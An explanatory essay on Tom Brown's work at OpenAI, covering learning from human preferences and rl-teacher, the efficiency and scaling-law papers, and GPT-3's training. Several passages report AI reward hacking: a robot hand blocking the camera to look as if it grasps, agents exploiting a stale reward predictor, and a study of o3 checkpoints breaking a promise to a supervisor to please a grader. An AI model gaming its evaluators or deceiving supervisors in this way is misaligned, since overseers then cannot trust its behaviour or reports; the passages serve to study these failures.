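# Tom Brown's work at OpenAI, from early engineering to GPT-3

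## Early engineering at OpenAI and the rl-teacher tool

Tom B. Brown is a machine-learning engineer and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Zero G Talent's *Tom Brown* lists him as its chief compute officer. He previously worked twice at OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT. During his first stay, which began in 2016, he wrote supporting software and then helped to build a system that learns its goal from people's judgements, an early form of the method AI companies now use to turn raw language models into assistants. During his second, he became the first-listed author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In most of this work, Brown helped to scale up ideas that other people had already tried on a small scale.

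### From start-ups to OpenAI

Brown described his early career in *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an interview with the start-up incubator Y Combinator, transcribed by InfoCaptor. In 2009, at 21, he became the first employee of Linked Language, a company two friends had started. He went back to university, then became the first engineer at MoPub, a mobile-advertising firm, where by his own account he struggled as a programmer. In 2012 he co-founded Solid Stage, which made tools for running servers, but left partway through Y Combinator's programme because he still did not understand what the company was going to build. He then worked at Grouper, a dating service that sent three men and three women out for drinks. Greg Brockman, then at the payments company Stripe, was one of Grouper's most frequent customers, and he and Brown became close.

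Brown left Grouper in June 2014, burnt out. That year, friends suggested to him that machines might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes, according to IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026), whose headline misstates his job. He wavered for about six months, worried about his B-minus in linear algebra. He then worked a three-month contract at the streaming company Twitch, which paid for six months of study. He took an online machine-learning course, worked on practice problems from the competition site Kaggle, studied two textbooks, and used a graphics chip (GPU) mostly to practise image classification.

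As soon as OpenAI was announced, Brown wrote to Brockman, one of its founders, and offered to help in any way, including mopping floors. Brockman answered that few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems, meaning software that runs across many computers. They kept in touch monthly, and after a couple of months Brockman asked him to build an environment in which AI programs could play the video game StarCraft. Brown did no machine learning for roughly his first nine months at OpenAI.

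Brown's own dates are imprecise. He said he joined about a year after June 2014, but OpenAI was still new on 11 December 2015, when MIRI, a research institute he had also considered joining, welcomed it in *OpenAI and other news* (2015). OpenAI's *Team update* of January 2017 listed him among the people who had arrived since the previous update, which Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* dates to 16 August 2016. So he probably joined the staff in the second half of 2016. That leaves little time for nine months without machine learning before a machine-learning paper in June 2017, so either he started on StarCraft before he was formally on staff or the period was shorter than nine months. His claim to have been one of the first 20 employees is about right, since the January update counts 45 people and names 22 newcomers, which leaves 23 already there.

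Brown stayed at OpenAI for about a year, then spent about a year at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. According to The Org's *Tom Brown*, he worked there with Ian Goodfellow's team on ways to attack and defend machine-learning systems. By his own chronology, he returned to OpenAI around 2018, and a 2019 paper lists OpenAI as his employer.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers repeatedly run it on examples, measure its error as a single number called the loss, and use an algorithm to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent, such as a game player or a simulated robot. The agent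 learns from a reward, a number that scores what it has just done, rather than from examples of correct moves. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely, and the resulting rule for choosing actions is called the agent's policy.

Somebody has to write that reward, and in a video game the score will do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives scrambling an egg as a harder case, because the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings and it is not clear which one. A rough approximation is risky because the agent will maximise the approximation instead of the intended goal. The paper, published in June 2017, was joint work between OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. Brown was the third of its six authors, after Christiano and Leike. The team replaced the written reward with a second neural network, the reward predictor, trained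 on human choices.

The system runs as a loop whose parts work at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and the program records what happens.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recordings and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or marks the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the program discards it.
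4. An algorithm adjusts the reward predictor's parameters to fit all the choices so far.
5. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent on the predictor's scores, and the improved agent supplies new clips.

Step 4 needs a way to get from scores to choices. Add up the predictor's rewards over every moment of clip 1 and call the total R1; do the same for clip 2 and call it R2. The model's probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

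P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise contests into ratings. If R1 = 2 and R2 = 1, the probability that the person picks clip 1 is exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the person's choice. It is −ln(0.73) = 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and −ln(0.27) = 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. A tie counts as half of each choice and gives a loss of 0.81. A wrong prediction also leads to a larger correction, because the adjustment to each clip's total is proportional to 0.27 if the person picks clip 1 and 0.73 if the person picks clip 2.

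Only the difference between the totals matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so the predictor's rewards have no natural zero, and the system rescales them before passing them to the agent.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is much better than the other, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. This lowers the probability in the worked example from 0.73 to 0.71. It also keeps the probability of any answer from falling below 0.05, which limits the loss from one mistake to about 3.

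To make good use of the person's time, they trained several predictors on different samples of that person's choices and asked about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

People gave comparisons rather than scores out of ten because they turned out to be much more consistent at comparing, even though a score carries more information. OpenAI had the same problem with scores two years later, when it tried 1-to-10 ratings on text and they drifted during training as the raters got used to the model's improving output.

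### What a few hundred labels bought

The robot tests used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. With 700 human labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, which a program generated from the true reward, they did slightly better than those agents, perhaps because the predictor also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before success. The human results deserve some caution because each is a single run, while the comparison curves average five runs, and one of the authors labelled two of the eight tasks.

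Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent could not read off its goal. In most games human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. On the driving game Enduro, human labels beat standard reinforcement learning, because random driving almost never overtakes another car, while the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because one or two seconds of Qbert is hard to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), the DeepMind half of the team, wrote in *Learning through human feedback* that the system failed altogether on Qbert and Breakout. The paper, however, reports that agents with synthetic labels improved substantially on Breakout, though they never matched the true reward.

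A day of Atari training cost about $25 in rented computing, and 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The paper's main contribution was to make human feedback roughly as cheap as the computing. The basic idea had already appeared in earlier research.

Matching a known reward only tests the method, which is useful where no reward exists, so the researchers also used it to teach a backflip to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent got through about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by terms for height and speed. It worked, but the backflip was less graceful. Another 800 comparisons taught a two-legged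 robot to run on one leg, and 1,300 taught a driver in the game Enduro to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave all of this feedback themselves, so these demonstrations are weak evidence of how well an outsider would have done.

### The rl-teacher tool

On 3 August 2017, OpenAI released a free version of the system, called rl-teacher, in the post *Gathering human feedback*. It has three parts: a reward predictor that plugs into any agent, an example agent with a choice of three ready-made learning algorithms, and a web page where a person compares clips. OpenAI said the system was under 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents.

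The instructions for *rl-teacher* first have the user train an agent on the simulator's built-in reward, which shows that the simulator and the agent work. Next, the user trains an agent using the reward predictor and 1,400 synthetic labels, which tests the predictor. A person gives feedback only after both steps, so a disappointing result at that stage probably comes from the feedback. This order is sensible because a fault in the simulator, the agent, the predictor or the feedback can produce the same visible result, an agent that does not learn.

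The sample run with human feedback uses Reacher, a simulated arm that normally moves its tip to a target. The user asks for 175 initial labels. Before any learning begins, the arm moves at random while the program records 875 short segments. The program turns segments into video clips, uploads them, and waits, showing 0 of 175 comparisons completed. On a web page, the user goes through pairs of clips and chooses the one in each pair that looks more like the behaviour they want. The instructions suggest teaching the arm to spin counter-clockwise, which the built-in reward would never produce. After the 175th answer, the program trains the predictor until it stops improving. The agent then starts learning from the predictor's scores, and a new pair arrives every few seconds for as long as the user continues.

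Brown was the lead author and owner of rl-teacher, though he did not invent its method or write all of its code. SourcePulse's *Tom Brown* lists the tool as his project, and the original code is under his personal account, nottombrown. The acknowledgements in *rl-teacher* thank Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, for the design of the system. They credit Max Harms with "substantial portions" of the code, including tuning one of the learning algorithms and training a robot ballerina, the project's showpiece. Harms adapted code by Kevin Frans, and Catherine Olsson improved the documentation. Brown seems to have had a similar role in the paper's experiments, as the instructions for the hired labellers told them to message "@tom" on Slack if the server ran out of clips.

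It is less certain whether Brown still worked at OpenAI when rl-teacher was released on 3 August 2017. Leike and colleagues placed him there on 12 June. The version of the paper in that year's NIPS proceedings lists Google Brain as his employer, with a footnote that he did the work at OpenAI, so he changed jobs between the two. If he stayed at OpenAI for a year and started after mid-August 2016, he was still there on the day of release, but near the end of his stay. In either case, OpenAI presented rl-teacher as its own interface.

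### When the score and the goal come apart

The agent never sees what the person wants. It sees the predictor's score, and several things can separate the two.

Training can go wrong if people stop giving feedback early. The reward predictor has learned only from situations in the clips, so its output is guesswork when the agent improves and reaches new ones. The agent is then drawn to whatever the predictor rates too highly. In Pong, agents whose predictor got no fresh labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

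More feedback does not help if the person giving it cannot see the problem. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The judge approved, which trained the agent to do it again. The team fixed this by drawing thick lines in the scene so that judges could estimate depth, but a fix like this requires someone to notice the problem first.

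Both troubles came back when OpenAI moved the method from robots to text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a paper with Brown as fourth of eight authors, started from a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers now chose the best of four passages. To stop the model from drifting into nonsense that happened to score well, the authors subtracted a penalty from the reward:

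R = r − β × ln(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward predictor's score for a passage, π is the probability of the passage under the model in training, ρ is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a passage ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β, or 0.23 at β = 0.1, the value used for news summaries.

This worked well for simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's cheerful story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. With 60,000 labels, the model's summaries beat human-written ones in 96% of cases on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, but the model was mostly copying. On news articles it copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and labellers preferred the output of a trivial program that returned the article's first three sentences to the model's summaries, by 60% to 40%.

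Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying. The first was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. In a check of 30 news articles, the copying model was accurate 29 times, against 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. This does not explain why labellers ranked copied text above good human summaries, which Ziegler and colleagues attributed to the labellers' working habits. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is quick, so a labeller who checks mainly for that gets through more work. This second explanation is more uncomfortable because it means the predictor correctly learned the labellers' preferences, but those preferences favoured the wrong summaries. The robot hand had a similar problem, caused by a badly placed camera rather than a hurried reader.

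The same paper describes a bug, introduced while reorganising the code, that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training pushed the model towards whatever people liked least. The bug also flipped the sign of the penalty that kept the model close to natural language, but the penalty still worked, presumably because the two reversals cancelled out. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as low as possible, instead of the gibberish that would normally have made the mistake obvious. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that stops the line in a Toyota factory, so that any labeller could halt training.

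That failure was obvious once someone looked. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour is much harder to catch, because it acts exactly like a model that shares its developers' aims for as long as the grader rewards what they intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty, and the other's described the reverse. They then gave the copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a version from early in the run broke the promise 40%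 of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For a version from late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%.

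## Estimating what more computing will buy: "AI and Efficiency" and the scaling laws

A laboratory has to pay for a large training run before anyone knows how good the model will be. During Brown's second stay at OpenAI, two findings by his colleagues made the result look more predictable. Language models improved steadily as training compute grew, and the compute needed for a fixed result kept falling. In the interview that InfoCaptor transcribed, Brown said he concluded from these two gains, which multiply, that AI would become much more capable within a few years. The straightness of the compute trend in particular convinced him to "pivot all of my work into scaling", which he had not worked on before. He is an author of the papers on both findings, though he led neither.

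### Counting operations to a fixed target

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI published a measurement of it in May 2020, in a blog post, *AI and Efficiency*, and a longer paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper covers image classification because it offered a long record, going back to AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Danny Hernandez led the research, and Brown "paired on initial experiments, scoping, and debugging".

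Hernandez and Brown used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as their test. They trained AlexNet from public code and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. AlexNet scored 79.1%, which became the target. (Its creators had reported 83.0%, possibly with a different way of testing.) Hernandez and Brown then trained 14 later networks, mostly with standard settings, and got the figures for a fifteenth, EfficientNet, from its designers. For each network, they multiplied the number of passes through the training images needed to reach the target by the number of images and the operations per image, which gave the total operations used in training.

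AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Both used the same number of images, so the ratio of their compute is (90 × 0.77)/(4 × 0.39), or 44. Most of the reduction came from making fewer passes. Newer networks did not always need less compute. VGG-11, from 2014, was ultimately more accurate than AlexNet but used 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level. The trend therefore follows only the network that needed the least compute at each date.

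A 44-fold fall over seven years is about 5.5 halvings, or one every 15 or 16 months; Hernandez and Brown give 16. OpenAI took Moore's law to mean that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, which gives a factor of 11 over the same period. Multiplying 44 by 11 suggests that a dollar went roughly 480 times further in 2019 than in 2012, at least for this one task. The factor of 11 is a prediction from Moore's law, not a measurement of chip prices, and OpenAI acknowledged that the hardware trend had recently slowed.

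The figure of 44 also depends on the training schedule and on when AlexNet's training stopped. The standard training recipe cut the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) tenfold after 30 passes, and many networks reached AlexNet's level at exactly pass 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, so part of the 44 reflects a better schedule rather than better networks. AlexNet had also nearly finished learning by pass 62, when it scored 78.8%. If its creators had stopped there, the same method would have given 30 instead of 44.

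Hernandez and Brown also made rougher estimates for translation and games:

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Fall in training compute | Time between them | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
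| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

The translation figures come from other people's training runs. Seq2Seq used about 4.0 × 10^19 operations. The smaller version of the Transformer, the network design that GPT-2 also uses, took 3.3 × 10^18 for its full training run but matched Seq2Seq a fifth of the way through, so it needed about 61 times fewer operations to reach the same performance. The game figures deserve less weight. Each comes from one research group improving its own system over a short time, and the original Dota system needed some of its computing because the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks during training.

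Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that this is a small amount of evidence. They picked tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which researchers agreed there had been large progress, which probably favours high rates. They also counted only the final training run, so the factor of 44 leaves out the computing used in the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design.

On balance, though, they thought their method underestimated progress, because it starts counting only once some system has reached the target. It therefore leaves out the progress that let AlexNet do what no earlier system could. Similarly, matching AlphaGo at Go by simply enlarging DQN, an earlier game-playing network, could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

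Hernandez and Brown then combined the two trends that had impressed Brown. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency on the AlexNet target had improved 25-fold by 2018. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times more compute to match the largest systems of 2018. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, since it applies a rate from image classification to systems that play games and process text.

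### A straight line for loss

"AI and Efficiency" deals with a level of performance that some system has already reached. A laboratory deciding whether to pay for a bigger model needs a forecast, and the scaling-laws paper of January 2020 offered one. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data or parameters grow.

A language model's error is in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss has the same form as the reward predictor's. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a team led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish trained Transformers of many sizes and recorded this loss. Brown wrote the optimised Transformer code with Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford, so he helped to produce the line he found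 so convincing.

The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and back, which the team excluded because the trend was cleaner without them. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. All the text came from one collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and most runs used the same batch size and passages of 1,024 tokens. Changing the shape of the network while holding the number of parameters roughly constant hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

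When neither data nor model size was the bottleneck, loss followed a power law in compute:

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10^19 operations. One unit gives a predicted loss of 2.66, and ten units give 2.37. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Going from one unit to ten raises the model's typical probability for the right token from about 7% to about 9%. The improvement is slow, since halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute, but it was attractive because it seemed dependable.

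Brown remembered the line as running over 12 orders of magnitude, but the paper gives eight for compute and six for model size. Kaplan and colleagues had trained most models at one fixed batch size, which wastes compute, so they calculated how much each run would have needed without that waste. The exponent was 0.057 for the raw data and 0.050 for the corrected data, and they recommended using the corrected one for predictions.

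The same fits led to the advice that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger, train it on only about twice as much text, and stop well before it has learned all it can. Other researchers revised the balance between model size and text in 2022.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the scaling laws and knew they could not hold forever. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero. Their formulas also contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows, though they thought that point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a constant to the formula for the loss that remains however much compute is used, and treats such laws as local fits whose slope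 may differ in another setting. A laboratory can use one to predict the loss of the next model up with the same recipe, but the prediction becomes riskier with each further step up and each change of recipe.

### Loss and abilities

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not predict which skills a model will have, which is what most people want to know. Loss is an average over all tokens, and it can barely move while a model becomes much better at one skill. Kaplan and colleagues warned about this in 2020, comparing loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without any indication of which technologies are behind the growth.

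The gap matters more now that developers train models with reinforcement learning after text prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a shared measure of model capability in November 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't account for the reinforcement-learning stage, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

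oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) gives similar evidence from models with downloadable weights. It estimates that even when loss stayed the same, their ability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best such models, with a range of 35% to 75%.

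### Why later estimates of efficiency differ

A 44-fold gain in seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold a year, which would compound to 280,000-fold over seven years. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. From three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, they estimated that ability rises by 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of e (2.72). Among the best models, ability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no gain to fiftyfold, mainly because the effect of compute on ability differs among the three families.

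The results differ partly because the two methods measure different things. Hernandez and Brown held one image test fixed and counted operations. Ho and colleagues started from test scores, so they counted anything that raised a score without more training compute, including better data, as a better algorithm. They also assumed that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, and said they lacked the data to check.

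Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption and found it wrong for the most important case. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, these changes and the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

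They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extended to 2023 computing budgets, their curves give an efficiency gain of 352-fold for the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, 3.7-fold for the 2022 change in how to divide compute, and 2.6-fold for everything else they included. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

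The revised total of 3,360 is a long extrapolation, because no network in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters. The ICML 2026 abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) put the total at 6,930, about twice as high. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale rests on direct measurement and is much more reliable than either total.

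It also changes how to read the 2020 results. AlexNet's training run took about 3 × 10^17 operations, a tiny amount by later standards, so a method that holds the target at AlexNet's level would miss any gain that appears only in bigger runs. This may not matter much for images, because Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months, close to their main result, when they set the target at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network. Their translation figures, halving times of six months and four months, look more doubtful as a trend. Both come from comparing LSTM systems with the Transformer, so they may reflect one very good invention rather than a rate likely to continue.

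The measured gain depends on the choice of calculation even when the methods being compared are the same. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, the gain is 3.3-fold. But if the company uses its 2026 methods at the old budget of 10^25, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The 3.3-fold figure is more relevant to a company about to buy more chips, and the 2.5-fold figure to one limited to the chips it has.

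Kaplan's December 2026 article makes the broader claim that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, a total that includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish also credited better algorithms with a large part of recent gains, 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Kaplan's and McCandlish's claims concern finished models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and left out reinforcement learning, so both accounts can be right.

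The two researchers who led the scaling-laws paper now give a lot of credit to algorithms, though Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These views are compatible if the best methods show their full advantage only in large runs. A laboratory would then need a lot of computing to benefit from those methods, and perhaps even to notice them, since a method worth keeping may look mediocre in a small test.

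## Training and testing GPT-3

The scaling laws came from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI then bet that the trend would continue in much larger models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the result, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

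### Who did what

Brown is listed first among 31 authors, but he shares equal credit with Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah. According to the paper's statement of contributions, he was one of the seven people who built the models, the training infrastructure and the methods for splitting a model across chips. He was also one of the four who ran the training experiments, the eight who built the tests and the ten who wrote the paper. Only Brown and Dario Amodei belong to all four groups, and Amodei also designed and led the research.

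The main ideas came from other people. Alec Radford first showed that language models could learn from examples in a prompt. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a very large model would keep improving, and their scaling laws guided the choice of its size. Mann and Radford collected and filtered the text. In *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, Brown (2020) called himself "one of many authors" and an "end consumer" of the scaling laws.

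### Chips, software and size

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on TPUs, Google's AI chips, with Google's TensorFlow software. For GPT-3 it switched to Nvidia's GPUs and a different software library, PyTorch. In the interview that InfoCaptor transcribed, Brown said OpenAI switched partly because PyTorch on GPUs was better software than TensorFlow on TPUs. Reliable software let the team build a complete working system and try out changes quickly. His interviewer credited him as "the one engineer" behind the move, which is probably too generous, because seven people share the credit for the training infrastructure.

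The team trained eight models, from 125 million parameters in 12 layers to 175 billion in 96, to see how each ability changed with size. The design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. The main change was that every other layer let each token draw only on nearby text, which reduces computation.

The largest model did not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and the V100 GPUs that OpenAI used, in a cluster supplied by Microsoft, hold at most 32 gigabytes each. The team therefore divided the large matrix multiplications within each layer among several chips and also placed different layers on different chips. The first method makes chips exchange partial results constantly, while the second can leave some chips idle until others finish. Brown and colleagues chose the model's width and depth to balance the load among the chips. They were free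 to do this because the scaling-laws work had found that a network's shape hardly affects its loss.

### Choosing the text

Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 and kept 570 gigabytes. To decide what to keep, they trained a simple classifier to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw Common Crawl. It gave each document a score between 0 and 1, and a random draw then settled the matter. The rule works out as

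P(document kept) = (2 − score)^−9

A document with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one with 0.5 had less than 3%, and one with 0 had 1 in 512. The team kept some low-scoring documents so that the model would also see text unlike the curated collections. They also removed near-duplicates, which cut the data by about 10%.

They then added four better collections and showed the model more of these than their size alone would justify:

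| Source | Share of training | Passes through the source | Tokens available (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 |
| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 1.9 | 12 |
| Books2 (more books from the internet) | 8% | 0.43 | 55 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 |

GPT-3's training thus included more than three passes through Wikipedia but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. The figures in the WebText2 row are slightly inconsistent, since a 22% share of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, or about 3.5 passes through 19 billion. Repeating text risks some memorisation, which the team accepted in return for better training data.

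### The compute, the loss and the Chinchilla revision

All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. GPT-3's training compute was therefore roughly

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations

The paper gives a total of 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, because the largest model had slightly fewer than 175 billion parameters. That is about a million times AlexNet's training compute. For most of its training, the model processed 3.2 million tokens between adjustments to its parameters, so it was adjusted a little over 90,000 times.

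Brown said that he had given the straight line about a 60% chance of continuing this far, and that the physicists behind the scaling laws were more confident. Brown and colleagues extended the predicted trend by two orders of magnitude and found "only a slight (if any) departure" from it.

GPT-3 followed the predicted scaling trend, but it was not the best use of the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that developers should increase model size and training text at the same rate. The 2020 scaling laws had favoured increasing model size, and the GPT-3 team trained all eight models on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, therefore got only about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

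To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind (2022) reported training it on 1.3 trillion tokens, about 19 per parameter. Chinchilla did better than GPT-3 and Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, on a wide range of tests. The comparison with Gopher is fairer because the two were trained with the same compute, while Chinchilla used about 1.7 times as much as GPT-3.

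At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's training compute would have suited a model of about 53 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. That model would have needed less than a third as much compute to run. But OpenAI's five sources held only 499 billion tokens, so the company would have needed to find more text or repeat what it had. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), later studies have mostly agreed that model size and the amount of training text should grow together, though one found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

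### Examples in the prompt

The usual way to adapt a language model to a task in 2020 was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot learning leaves the parameters unchanged and puts the examples in the prompt:

Translate English to French. sea → mer, cheese → fromage, window →

The model continues the text, ideally with "fenêtre". This prompt is few-shot because it has more than one example. It would be one-shot with only "sea → mer", and zero-shot with only the instruction. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for 10 to 100 examples of most tasks. Where they could, the team tried different numbers of examples on separate labelled questions and used the number that worked best, so the few-shot scores depended on somewhat more labelled data than the prompts contained.

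On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat the 68.0% of a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its parameters. On CoQA, a series of questions about a passage, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, against 90.7 for the best fine-tuned system. Examples made much more difference on WebQuestions, another quiz, where the score rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% few-shot.

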